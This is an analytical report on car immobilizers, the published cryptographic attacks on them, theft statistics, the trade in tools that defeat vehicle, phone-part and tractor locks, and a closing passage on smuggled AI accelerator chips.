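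An attacker could make Tesla's second-generation key for the Model S fall back to an older, weaker way of answering, which undid much of the benefit of its longer cryptographic key.

A thief would still have to bring a reader close to the owner's key. If the car had an ordinary ignition lock, the thief would then have to defeat only its mechanical parts. "You're downgrading the security to what it was in the '80s," Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham told TechSpot.

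Toyota gives each car its own 80-bit key, but the immobilizer contains the method used to generate it. Anyone who reads that method out of one immobilizer can work out the key of every car that relies on it.

### A tractor display

There has been less research on tractors. The best-known demonstration came in August 2022 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where an Australian researcher who goes by Sick Codes showed that he had taken full control of John Deere touchscreen displays by running a version of the video game *Doom* on one. The work took him months. He had the displays on his workbench and had to attach equipment to their circuit boards, which is much more access than a thief needs with a car key. The displays ran old, unpatched operating systems, and once he had made one treat him as an authorized dealer, he could open service logs meant for dealers.

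The person with this kind of access is normally the owner, so having to open the case is much less of an obstacle than it would be for a thief. But the display is only one of the tractor's computers, and controlling it does not by itself let someone enrol a replacement engine controller. The demonstration mostly showed that the display accepted imitated signs of a dealer visit as genuine.

### From introduction to break

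The table below shows the number of years from each transponder's introduction to the first publication of a practical attack on cars that used it. The count starts from the design paper for DST40 and from the earliest data sheet for Megamos Crypto.

| Transponder | Introduced | Practical attack published | Years between | Use after the break or in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 1996 | 2005 | 9 | Still in vehicles from Tesla, McLaren, Karma and Triumph almost 15 years later |
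| Hitag2 | 1996 | 2012 | 16 | In 2015, still one of the two ciphers in nearly all recent European cars |
| Megamos Crypto | 1997 | 2015 (ready in 2013) | 18 (16 without the injunction) | In 2015, the other of the two |
| DST80 | 2008 | 2020 | 12 | Affected cars built from 2008 to at least 2019 |

The table's figures of nine to eighteen years, about as long as a car stays on the road, are best read as upper limits on how long each lock was secure. The weaknesses were mostly there from the start. Verdult calls them plain design mistakes that left the systems open to attack from their introduction. The dates therefore reflect when researchers took an interest more than when the locks became weak, and we know from the Tango Programmer that somebody in the trade had worked out Megamos Crypto before the academics did.

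According to the article in ;login:, the first attack often follows within weeks of a secret design leaking. For Hitag2, the first study of the cipher's strength came two years after the leak, and the six-minute attack came three years after that. Carmakers could have used those five years to switch.

Few carmakers replaced the broken cipher. Existing cars would have needed new keys, and Bono and colleagues thought long production cycles might delay a change of cipher for years even in new models. A Ford sold in 2005 that lasted fifteen years relied throughout on a key that researchers had publicly broken. Bono and colleagues suggested wrapping car keys in aluminium foil as a stopgap, but admitted that few people would put up with it.

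Verdult and colleagues put the cost of a better chip at a dollar or less per car, in cars that sold for $50,000 and more, and were surprised that the industry was reluctant to switch. The expense was in changing everything that had to work with the new chip. Compatibility also seems to explain the 32 zeros in the Megamos keys.

DST40 stayed in use longest in some of the most expensive cars. Wouters, Marin and colleagues (2019) found it in the key of the Tesla Model S and could copy that key in seconds. The supplier had sold the same system to other makers, and *Compromising the Tesla Model X keyless entry system* (2021) lists McLaren, Karma and the motorcycle maker Triumph. The system uses no metal key, so a copied transponder was enough to open the car and drive off.

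Tesla is also the clearest exception to the rule that locks cannot be repaired once a car is on the road. After the researchers reported the DST80 fault in its 2018 cars, the company sent out a fix over the air, according to TechSpot. It could do this because the fault lay in settings and software that the car could change, and because the car had a permanent link to the company. The older Toyotas and Kias had no such link.

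### Is a laboratory break a theft?

Carmakers and chipmakers have often responded to these studies by saying, with some justification, that attacking an immobilizer in a university is very different from stealing a car. Bono and colleagues themselves wrote that their results did not mean theft was easy. An attacker who has recovered a DST40 key still has to get into the car and defeat the ignition lock. The six-minute figure for Hitag2 excludes the time needed to get the password and identification number, as well as the years that several groups had spent on the cipher.

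A published attack that uses $200 of equipment sets an upper limit on how well the lock can protect a car against a skilled thief. The actual protection may be lower, because thieves may know a cheaper attack. When Verdult and colleagues began their work on Megamos Crypto, local police had told them that some cars were disappearing in ways nobody could explain, and the police strongly suspected electronic devices sold for car diagnosis. Such a device can make the car accept a new key without anyone breaking the cipher.

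No laboratory study can show how often anyone uses the attack it describes. The researchers chose which cars to examine, mostly from those they owned or could borrow, and they had no crime data. Cars with secure locks and cars with broken ones may even have the same theft rate for years if thieves find it easier to steal the keys from the owner's house.

The published record is also lopsided because researchers seldom write about systems they failed to break. Bokslag's published failure with the Opel cipher is a rare exception. Counting papers will therefore make immobilizers look somewhat weaker than they are.

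### Whether modern ciphers have held

Newer immobilizers use AES, as both Verdult and Bono recommended, and nobody has published a practical attack on AES itself.

The protocols around the cipher have had less scrutiny. In 2012, Verdult and colleagues found that the AES transponders on the market used a public cipher inside a proprietary protocol that outsiders could not check. By the time of the Megamos paper, they knew of only one supplier, Atmel, that had published its whole design for review.

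The Tesla Model X is a good test because its key used modern cryptography in a certified security chip. *Compromising the Tesla Model X keyless entry system* describes an attack that did not break that chip. The key accepted software updates by radio without proper checks, so the researchers could take it over and obtain the signal that unlocks the car. Once inside, they connected to the car and enrolled their own key, because the enrolment procedure did not properly verify that the new key was genuine. The whole attack took minutes. Tesla had made the everyday identity check very strong but left a gap in the step that decides which keys the check will accept.

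Relay attacks avoid the cipher altogether. The key to a keyless car answers whenever it receives the right signal, so two thieves with radio equipment can pass the car's signal to a key inside the owner's house and carry back the correct answer, which the real key has computed. In 2011 Aurélien Francillon and colleagues showed that this worked against the keyless systems then on the market, in some cases over distances of at least 100 metres, and by 2019 Wouters and colleagues could cite reports of thieves using relay equipment bought online. A stronger cipher would not help, because challenge and response proves that the other side has the secret but not that it is nearby. To detect a relay, the car would have to measure how long the answer takes to arrive, since a radio signal cannot travel faster than light and the detour adds delay.

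## What theft statistics show about immobilizers

Economists and criminologists have used theft records to study how immobilizers affected actual thefts, which laboratory attacks can't show. Most conclude that immobilizers cut car theft substantially.

The effect of immobilizers on theft is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years. Vehicle crime in England and Wales began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles on the road had an electronic immobilizer, according to *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Burglary rose and fell at about the same time, which immobilizers can hardly explain. Cars with immobilizers were also newer than cars without them, and a car's age affects how likely thieves are to take it.

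### The Dutch natural experiment

The EU rule that required immobilizers in all new cars from October 1998 offers a way around this problem. Lawmakers may have passed it because car theft had soared in the early 1990s, so simply comparing total thefts before and after the rule would mislead. But the rule applied only to new cars, so whether a car had an immobilizer depended on when it was built, not on how attractive it was to thieves. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) therefore treats the rule as a natural experiment, an outside event that sorts subjects into groups much as a researcher would. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer also rose quickly, from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998, while other security features spread much more slowly.

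A study of Dutch car thefts used the national vehicle authority's record of every theft from 1995 to 2008, which included the car's model and year of first registration. It covered 24 models, from the small Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, with a theft rate for each model at each age in each calendar year, or 3,597 rates in total. Data from the German insurer Allianz showed when each model got the immobilizer as standard equipment, always between 1995 and 1998. The study excluded models such as the Audi 80, which got the immobilizer as part of a redesign, because the effects of the two changes could not be separated.

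Their main equation was roughly this:

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with a standard immobilizer) + effects of calendar year, car age, model and year of manufacture + error

The calendar-year effect controls for anything that changed theft for all cars at once, such as a police campaign. The year-of-manufacture effect controls for the gradual improvement of other security features. The equation can still isolate the immobilizer's effect because carmakers added immobilizers to different models in different years. For example, an immobilizer was standard on a 1996 Volkswagen Golf but not on a 1996 Renault Clio.

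One study estimated β at −0.72 and reported this as a 72 per cent lower risk of theft. The figure compares cars with immobilizers to cars without them on the same streets. If a thief gives up on a new Golf and steals an old one instead, thefts of cars with immobilizers fall by one and thefts of cars without them rise by one. The gap between the two groups widens by two, although the total number of thefts hasn't changed.

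To allow for this, van Ours and Vollaard added a term for unprotected cars in the years after protected versions of the same model went on sale. Thieves took these older cars about 26 per cent more often than they otherwise would have, and the immobilizer's estimated net effect fell to 46 per cent. The 26 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size. A separate comparison of 11 models observed both before and after the change gave a net effect of about 50 per cent. The researchers found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles, as Dutch motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

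The protection did not fade during the study period. Cars built up to ten years after the immobilizer became standard had about the same theft rate as the first fully equipped ones. But the data stop in 2008, before researchers published the practical attacks on Hitag2 and Megamos Crypto. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a Dutch police report that thieves took about ten years to learn how to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

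### Fifty per cent or forty

The journal version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates a smaller fall in theft, of 40 per cent, and that averting one theft required equipping 34 cars at €50 each. The total is €1,700 per theft averted, compared with about €1,500 in the working paper.

The working paper's cost calculation uses a theft rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a car life of 14.5 years, so an unprotected car has about a 7 per cent chance of being stolen over its life. Multiplying that chance by the percentage fall in theft gives the expected number of thefts that one immobilizer averts. With a 40 per cent fall, the same inputs reproduce the journal's figure of 34 cars per theft averted, so the difference in cost comes from the journal's smaller estimate of the fall in theft.

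| | Working paper (2013) | Journal version (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Net fall in theft | 46% | 40% |
| Thefts averted per equipped car | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Equipped cars per theft averted | 30 | 34 |
| Cost per theft averted, at €50 a car | €1,500 | €1,700 |

It is less certain why the effect itself shrank, but the way the coefficients were converted to percentages probably explains much of it. In the working paper, van Ours and Vollaard read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes because the equation predicts the logarithm of the theft rate. A coefficient of −0.46 multiplies the theft rate by e^−0.46, or 0.63, which is a fall of 37 per cent. The same conversion turns the gross figure of 72 per cent into 51 per cent, which agrees with the paper's raw averages of 3.9 thefts a year per 1,000 cars without a standard immobilizer and 1.9 with one. The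 journal's 40 per cent is close to the converted net figure of 37 per cent, though the researchers may have changed other things between the two versions.

Either way, the immobilizer was good value. The working paper cites estimates that one car theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000. The result depends on the Dutch theft rate of the mid-1990s. In a country with a fifth as much car theft, preventing one theft would cost more than €8,000.

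### Australia's mixed fleet

Australia made immobilizers compulsory in new vehicles from July 2001, but Ford and Holden had been adding them to their best-selling models since 1992, so in 2000 the country had many cars with immobilizers and many without. *Engine Immobilisers* (Potter and Thomas, 2001) compared the theft rates of the two groups, using police and registration data from every state. It treated Western Australia separately because the state government had already paid many owners to install immobilizers and then required them whenever a used car changed owners.

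The table gives thefts per 10,000 registered vehicles in 2000, outside Western Australia.

| | All vehicles | Built after 1991 | Share of the post-1991 thefts in which police recovered the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immobilizer | 140.1 | 47.8 | 68.5% |
| Immobilizer that met the Australian standard | 29.1 | 29.0 | 64.9% |
| Immobilizer that did not | 55.5 | 52.8 | 62.6% |

In the Australian comparison, the theft rate was 79 per cent lower for vehicles with an approved immobilizer, but only 39 per cent lower when the comparison was limited to vehicles built after 1991. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from comparing new cars with old ones. The 39 per cent is very close to the Dutch journal figure, but this is partly a coincidence, because the Australian comparison does not account for thieves who switched to unprotected cars.

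CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes by the evidence for them, rates immobilizers "Effective" based on this study. The site describes the study's design as a time series with several comparison groups, covering up to 11 years in some areas. It also notes that Potter and Thomas did not address cases in which theft was already falling before the immobilizer arrived, or thieves who switched to less secure cars. Kriven and Ziersch (2007), in *New car security and shifting vehicle theft patterns*, later found signs that thieves had switched to older Australian cars.

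The Australian data also show that some immobilizers were useless. Many Holdens had an encrypted system with a timed override, which switched the immobilizer off after a failed attempt to start the car, usually within two hours, so a thief only had to wait. Potter and Thomas found a theft rate of 63 per 10,000 for these cars, higher than for cars of the same period with no immobilizer. The rate was 29.6 for cars whose transponders had a fixed code that a thief could copy, and 23.4 for cars with fully encrypted ones. Models differ in their appeal to thieves, so the ranking is rough. Still, in 2000 an easy way around the lock seems to have mattered much more than the strength of its code.

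### The same fall in seven countries

Morgan and colleagues compared vehicle theft in England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia, the United States and Canada. For each country, they estimated the year in which half of vehicles had immobilizers. In the five years before that year, changes in theft ranged from a 33 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. In the five years after it, theft fell in every country, by 34 to 46 per cent.

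Australian car thefts kept rising until 2001, nine years after Ford and Holden began fitting immobilizers. They then fell by about half, from 127,141 in 2000 to 64,050 in 2006, according to Insurance News' *Car thieves immobilised*. The delay is good evidence that immobilizers do little to reduce the overall theft rate while thieves still have plenty of unprotected cars to choose from.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker in the United States. Morgan and colleagues estimated that half of American cars had immobilizers in 2006, but van Ours and Vollaard estimated that only about a third did around 2010. If the lower estimate is right, American theft fell sharply well before half the cars had immobilizers, and something else must have contributed.

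Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilizers with at least a quarter, and possibly half, of the fall in vehicle theft in England and Wales. They call the estimate exploratory because they had no control group. Theft of every kind fell over the same decades and is now 77 per cent below its 1995 peak in the national crime survey, according to the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* (2026).

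### Hyundai and Kia

American law never required immobilizers. Most carmakers adopted them anyway, but Hyundai and Kia were slow to do so. Immobilizers were standard on only 17 per cent of their 2011 models, compared with 92 per cent of other brands' models, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

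For years this seems to have made little difference. As late as 2019, insurers received theft claims on Hyundais and Kias at about the national rate, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). Then people posted videos on social media showing how to steal the cars. Claims began to climb in mid-2020 and were well above the national average from 2021. In the second half of 2023, insurers received 11.7 theft claims for every 1,000 Hyundais and Kias insured for a year, more than 11 times the rate in early 2020 and more than 8 times the rate for other brands.

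In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update for cars that had a factory alarm. If the driver locks the doors with the remote control, an updated car starts only with a key in the ignition. This is cruder than a proper immobilizer because an identical copy of the key also works, and drivers who lock the car with the switch on the door don't turn the protection on. The update came with a window sticker to warn thieves.

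The Highway Loss Data Institute compared claims on updated and non-updated cars in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for model, state, registered vehicles per square mile and the driver's age, among other things. Theft claims, which also cover stolen parts and belongings, were 46 per cent lower for the updated cars. Claims for theft of the whole car were 52 per cent lower. Vandalism claims were 50 per cent higher, probably because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine.

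Owners chose whether to get the update, which could bias the comparison. Those who did may also park more carefully, which would make the update look more effective than it was. But thefts of non-updated cars also fell in 2024, probably in part because thieves had begun to expect failure with either brand. If so, the comparison misses some of the update's benefit. By December 2024, the claim rate for eligible cars had dropped about 70 per cent from its peak but was still 10 or 11 per 1,000, while the average for all makes was below 3.

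The Hyundai and Kia case, which involved cars without immobilizers, also supports the Dutch finding. One complication is that the cars were just as easy to steal in 2019 as in 2022, but more people knew it by 2022.

### Joyriders and professionals

Some thieves take a car for a joyride or to get home after a night out. Others steal cars to sell them or strip them for parts, often as members of organized groups. Dutch and Australian data both suggest that immobilizers work better against joyriders than against thieves who steal for profit.

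Police investigators told van Ours and Vollaard that joyriders mostly take cheap cars parked on the street. The researchers' separate estimates by type of car showed that immobilizers had the largest effect on the cheapest ones. With the coefficients converted to percentages as above, theft fell by about half for city and economy cars, just over a quarter for compact and mid-size cars, and 15 per cent for executive cars such as the BMW 5-series, though this last estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Before immobilizers, thieves took new executive cars at about four times the rate of new city cars, so the cars most at risk had the smallest percentage reduction in theft.

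In Australia, Potter and Thomas used recovery as a rough sign of the thief's purpose, since a joyrider abandons the car and a professional usually doesn't. Their figures for vehicles built after 1991 indicate that immobilizers deterred both groups, but professionals less. Thefts in which police later recovered the car occurred at a rate of 32.7 per 10,000 vehicles without an immobilizer and 18.8 with an approved one, a difference of 43 per cent. For cars that police never found, the rates were 15.1 and 10.2, a difference of 32 per cent.

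The likely reason is that thieves can spread the cost of defeating an immobilizer over many cars. Someone who wants one ride home will not buy equipment or plan days ahead, but a group that steals cars every week can buy the equipment once and choose cars valuable enough to cover its cost. Professionals can also avoid the electronics entirely. In the first years after the EU rule, Dutch thieves took keys from showrooms, coats in restaurants and owners' homes, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. Morgan and colleagues found the same switch to burglary and robbery for car keys in Britain. Immobilizers therefore prevented many thefts but probably made some of the remaining ones more frightening for the victims.

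Casual thieves can also learn the methods professionals use. In 2016 Morgan and colleagues noted that devices for defeating immobilizers were already on sale but that few thieves seemed to use them. They suggested that there might be fewer would-be thieves, or that the price and planning involved, or cameras and number-plate readers, might deter casual thieves. They were most worried that word had not yet spread. In the United States, a few videos later showed anyone with a phone how to steal Hyundais and Kias.

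### Has the gain lasted?

By 2013–14, vehicle crime in England and Wales was about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, despite eight million more vehicles on the road. Recorded vehicle theft then rose by 3 per cent in the year to June 2015, the first increase in two decades. Morgan and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to thefts of scooters and motorcycles, which thieves can carry off without starting the engine.

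The increase later became much larger. Vehicle thefts reached 132,000 in the year to June 2023, up 13 per cent in a year, according to Barnet Post's *Rise in vehicle thefts in London* (2023). Matthew Moscrop, a police superintendent working nationally on vehicle theft, told the paper that organized crime groups were responsible for a large proportion of thefts and that police were trying to stop the sale of the technology these groups used.

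Police in England and Wales recorded 312,250 vehicle offences in the year to March 2026, 11 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the latest ONS figures. This category also includes thefts from vehicles, so the total is not comparable with the 132,000 figure.

In the United States, insurance claims provide a theft rate per insured vehicle, though they are not an official count of crimes. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft claims across all makes, for model years 2011 to 2022, stayed below 3 per 1,000 insured vehicles in every month from January 2019 to December 2024. The wave of Hyundai and Kia thefts is barely visible in that average.

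These totals don't distinguish cars that thieves started with a relay or a programming device from cars whose keys they stole. The rise in British thefts up to 2023 could reflect the spread of keyless cars and the tools for stealing them, or a stronger market for stolen vehicles and parts. It seems most likely that immobilizers still keep out most joyriders after 25 years, and that their effect on organized thieves was always smaller and has probably weakened.

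### When the owner wants the lock off

All of this evidence comes from owners who wanted the immobilizer to work. A theft enters the statistics when the owner reports it to the police or claims on insurance. Owners who disable the immobilizers in their own cars don't report it, so these statistics can't be used to estimate how many have done so.

An owner who wants to remove a lock is also much better placed than a thief. He has the key, which the 30-minute attack on Megamos Crypto required, he can take as long as he likes, and he can pay a mechanic to help.

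The studies contain some evidence about owners' attitudes, and it mostly shows that owners approve of immobilizers but make little effort to protect their cars. In a 1999 survey that Potter and Thomas cite, 77 per cent of Australians thought immobilizers very effective and 56 per cent wanted them compulsory in all vehicles. But in Western Australia, interest in subsidized immobilizers was declining by 1999, when the government made them compulsory. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90 per cent of car owners had added no security device beyond those that came with the car. Even during the American theft wave, Hyundai and Kia had updated only about 40 per cent of the eligible cars by the end of 2024, though some of the rest had probably been scrapped.

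Morgan and colleagues noted that most drivers don't know their car has an immobilizer and never have to switch it on. Drivers who don't notice a lock have no reason to remove it. A farmer whose tractor won't run at harvest notices the lock at once and loses money every day it stays on. Theft statistics can't be used to estimate how hard he would try to remove it.

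## The trade in tools that defeat the locks

Thieves and owners both buy circumvention tools, but in different markets. Car theft is a crime everywhere, so suppliers who sell to thieves have to disguise their products or choose their customers carefully. Companies can advertise openly to owners and repairers who want a phone or tractor to work again after a repair. This second market is probably larger, though nobody has measured either one.

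### Devices for starting cars

Drivers lose their keys, so there is always lawful demand for tools that enrol new ones. Locksmiths and independent garages buy programming devices for this, and several companies specialise in working out how each carmaker's enrolment works. The researchers who broke Megamos Crypto got the cipher from a device of this kind. A thief who gets into a car can use such a device just as a locksmith would.

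The American repair trade has tried to control the key codes instead of the devices. The National Automotive Service Task Force, an industry body, keeps a registry of vetted locksmiths who may obtain codes from carmakers and must record whose car they worked on. Such a system depends on people with access to the codes not leaking them. In May 2017 federal prosecutors in San Diego charged members of a Tijuana motorcycle club over the theft of about 150 Jeeps worth about $4.5 million. According to the prosecutors, the thieves had obtained the key codes from the manufacturer's database and enrolled the copied keys with a handheld device. Each Jeep had its own code, but this gave little protection once someone with access to the database was willing to look up codes for the gang.

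Keyless cars created a market for devices that need no enrolment. One kind is relay equipment, and another is the signal-injection device, which connects to the car's wiring and imitates the message that a valid key is present. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the official record of a British parliamentary committee, the Conservative MP Matt Vickers names both kinds alongside signal jammers. Jammers don't defeat an immobilizer, but they can stop a tracking device from reporting a stolen car's location.

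The parts for these tools cost little, but finished devices can sell for thousands of euros. In 2017 a team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 built a pair of relay radios for about $22. In 2023 the automotive engineer Ken Tindell described an injection device he had studied with the security researcher Ian Tabor, whose Toyota had disappeared. Tindell estimated that its components cost about $10, while devices of this type sold for up to €5,000. A gang stole Mitsubishi Outlanders with a device disguised as a handheld games console, which West Yorkshire Police valued at £20,000 in 2021.

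Most of the difference between $10 and £20,000 pays for research that the buyer would otherwise have to do. Thieves can afford the device because they can use it many times. Police in Dayton, Ohio, linked 76 stolen vehicles to one recovered device, according to K99.1 FM's *New Ohio law makes possession of certain car theft devices a felony* (2026). A £20,000 device used to steal 76 cars would cost about £260 per car.

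Thieves don't seem to need much training either. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, which American insurers fund, obtained a relay device in 2016 and tried it on 35 cars. Its staff opened 19 of them and drove 18 away. The bureau didn't choose the cars to be a representative sample, but a success rate of about half is enough for a thief who can try another car.

Police sometimes catch the suppliers as well as the thieves. In October 2022 Europol announced that forces in France, Spain and Latvia had arrested 31 people, searched 22 places and seized more than €1 million in criminal assets. The suspects included software developers and resellers, and they had marketed their product as a diagnostic tool. This disguise is hard to detect because real diagnostic tools can do many of the same things.

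British police forces attribute four in ten vehicle thefts in England and Wales to electronic devices, and six in ten in London, according to GB News' *New driving laws will crack down on keyless car thefts*. If the national share also held in the year to June 2023, thieves used devices in about 53,000 of the 132,000 vehicle thefts that police recorded. In London, the Metropolitan Police had already counted more than 6,000 thefts of cars and vans without the owner's key in 2014, 42 per cent of the total.

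These shares are uncertain. Police often have to guess how a car was stolen when nobody saw the theft and the car was never found, and the two London figures may not count the same things. GB News also cites a company that sells vehicle trackers, which reported that thieves took 97 per cent of the vehicles it recovered in 2024 without the key. Its customers probably own the kinds of cars that thieves with electronic tools prefer, and the company benefits when drivers worry about keyless theft.

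### Britain's ban on possession

Until recently, British police could prosecute someone for handling a theft device only if they could prove that somebody had used it in a specific crime, according to What Car?'s *Keyless car theft devices to be banned*. This requirement was mainly an obstacle to prosecuting suppliers. Hansard records that the government told a parliamentary committee it wanted to reach people who "keep just enough distance" from the thefts.

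Section 149 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess, import, make, adapt, supply or offer an electronic device in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that somebody will use it to steal a vehicle or something inside one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Courts may also presume that a convicted person's wealth came from crime, which should matter more to dealers than to joyriders.

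Under the Act, the accused has to produce enough evidence to make an innocent explanation a real issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is less severe than What Car? reported when it wrote that people would have to prove a legitimate purpose. A locksmith with trade records should be able to produce enough evidence easily. *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, from the NVCRP, a British partnership against vehicle crime, gives police work, approved security testing and the development of vehicle systems as examples of legitimate purposes.

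The offence has probably had less effect so far than the headlines suggest, because the published Act marks the section as not yet in force. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reported that possession was now illegal, and the NVCRP took the same view. But DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, explains that only some provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law. DWF's accompanying table lists vehicle-theft devices among the measures still waiting for a start date. The government has since brought other parts into force, including a child-abduction offence on 6 November, according to Head Topics' *UK Criminalises Detention of Children Abroad Without Consent Under New Law* (2026). It may have started the device offence too.

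Once in force, the offence will not apply to lawful dealers. What Car? noted that the law doesn't ban sales, so the devices may stay in circulation. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce but would also take away equipment that locksmiths and garages need. Ohio has made possession a felony, but prosecutors there must prove that the person intended to use the device for theft, according to K99.1 FM. Intent is harder to prove than reasonable suspicion.

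The British government is considering similar action on radio jammers. A 2006 law already covers them, but it is difficult to prove that a particular person used a jammer to cause interference, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK considers ban on owning signal jamming devices used by car thieves*. The department's consultation also asks about lawful uses, such as blocking smuggled phones in prisons.

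Section 149 concerns theft, so it doesn't reach someone who bypasses the lock on his own car, or the toolmaker who helps him.

### Programmers for phone parts

Repair shops are the main buyers of tools for paired phone parts. Replacing an iPhone's screen disabled its True Tone feature, so toolmakers, many of them in China, began selling small devices that copy the identity data from the old screen to the new one. These usually sell for less than $200, which a shop that replaces screens every day soon earns back.

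Copying works only when a phone relies on information that anyone holding the part can read. Early car keys that sent a fixed code had the same weakness. Toolmakers have had much less success with the fingerprint sensor, which shares a secret with the phone's processor. A phone maker can therefore block most cheap programming tools with a proper cryptographic check, but the check also blocks every honest repair that the maker hasn't authorized.

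Apple has changed the conditions several times through software updates:

- In spring 2018, an update left some iPhone 8 phones with unofficial screens unable to respond to touch. Apple restored the function in another update within weeks and warned that non-genuine screens might be of lower quality.
- In 2019, Apple added a warning on the iPhone 11 when the phone could not verify a new screen. Copying the old True Tone data did not remove it, so toolmakers and shops had to look for other ways.
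- In 2021, repairers found that replacing the screen on an iPhone 13 disabled Face ID unless they moved a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one, which took a microscope and a steady hand. After complaints, Apple changed the software so that Face ID kept working.

Toolmakers answer most of the manufacturers' changes with updates of their own, and many have extended their programming tools to batteries and cameras. Shops pay for equipment that may stop working on the next model. Customers may lose a feature to a manufacturer's update months after the repair, and they will probably blame the shop.

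Apple retreated twice, in 2018 and 2021, after complaints from customers and repairers, not because a toolmaker had beaten it. Owners can take their complaints to journalists or legislators, while a thief whose tool stops working after an update has nobody to complain to. This helps to explain why a maker can update an immobilizer without opposition but faces a public row over a phone screen.

Apple's decision in 2024 to accept used genuine parts should reduce the demand for copying, because shops can now fit those parts on supported phones and keep the features. It helps less with cheaper parts from other manufacturers. In the same announcement, Apple extended its theft lock to parts, which gave thieves a new reason to want a programming tool, since a stolen part with a clean identity would sell for more. The trade in phone tools therefore mostly, but not entirely, serves honest repairs.

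### Dealer software for farmers

Tractor owners wanted the software that John Deere gave only to its dealers. In March 2017 Jason Koebler reported for the technology site Motherboard that American farmers were getting it from invitation-only online forums, and that many of the copies came from Eastern Europe. He had to buy a $25 dummy part to get an invitation. Inside he found unauthorized copies of the dealer diagnostic program, files for the control units, and software that generated licence keys.

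The reason, a Nebraska farmer and repair campaigner told Koebler, was that Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to drive out and authorize a part that someone else had already installed. A farmer who needs that visit during harvest also loses time in the field, which may be worth more than the fee.

Koebler's report shows that the trade existed but not how many farmers took part. Those who did had reason to keep quiet, because copying the dealer's program infringed copyright even though an American exemption allowed owners to modify tractor software for repair. The forums were also inconvenient, since a buyer had to find the right version, trust a file from a stranger and know the machine well enough not to load the wrong settings.

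Deere's settlement of July 2026 requires it to offer owners the same functions on fair terms, which will help show why people bought the copies. If most farmers only wanted repairs, the unofficial trade should shrink once they can get a lawful tool at a reasonable price. If the trade continues, the price may still be too high, or some buyers may have wanted something that Deere is not allowed to sell.

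Emissions controls protect other people's air, and they are the obvious example of a lock that owners disable for reasons other than theft or repair. In November 2020 enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, or roughly 15 per cent of the trucks originally certified with them. The estimate covers road vehicles, not tractors, and the agency has an interest in showing that its enforcement matters. Still, these owners, though a minority, bought enough tools for disabling the controls to support an industry.

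### Owners who only want a repair

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals needed every ventilator they could get. Technicians could sometimes build one working ventilator from two broken ones, but a common model would not accept a monitor from another unit until someone synchronized the two with the manufacturer's tool. Koebler reported in July 2020 that repairers were using homemade substitutes for that tool, built by a man in Poland. Few people would call those technicians criminals, and the patients had a stronger interest in the repair than the manufacturer had in preventing it.

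A less urgent example, described by Rosborough, is the soft-serve machine in most McDonald's restaurants, which regularly fails during its cleaning cycle. Restoring it requires service menus and codes that the manufacturer does not share with them. An American start-up began selling a device that showed the restaurants what was wrong, and in November 2020 McDonald's told its franchisees to remove it, citing safety. The start-up took the dispute to court, and the franchisees, who owned their machines, could discuss it openly.

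The table compares the three trades.

| | Car theft devices | Phone part programmers | Unofficial tractor software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Thieves, often in organized groups | Repair shops and refurbishers | Farmers and independent mechanics |
| Reported prices | Up to €5,000 for injection devices; £20,000 for one linked to a British gang | Usually under $200 | Poorly documented; $25 to join one forum |
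| Ease of use | Little skill needed, but a device may work only on certain models | Easy for screen data; harder for newer parts and often impossible for fingerprint sensors | A laptop, a cable and some knowledge of the machine |
| Legal status | Britain has passed an offence of possession, which was not in force in July 2026; Ohio requires proof of intent | Shops can usually buy them openly | American owners may modify the software for repair, but copying the dealer's program infringes copyright |

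Prices are the least reliable part of the evidence on this trade. Police tend to value a seized device at the seller's asking price, which does not show what buyers paid. Repair campaigners have an incentive to understate prices, since they want to show that manufacturers overcharge owners. Reporters usually hear only from buyers who are willing to talk, which probably makes the owners' trade look more respectable than it is.

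### Smuggled accelerators and their repair

Accelerators are not yet bound to a governing controller, so no one sells a tool for removing the binding. If such a tool appeared, its customers could come from the smugglers who already move restricted chips into China, and its technicians from the workshops that repair those chips there.

The best recent estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined, equal to the computing power of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites the estimate in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

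According to Feldgoise, smuggling is easier because the chips are made outside the United States and often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Chips can be diverted at any of these sales. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the co-founder of an American server company with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). These are allegations, but they suggest that established companies, as well as shell firms, may take part in diversion.

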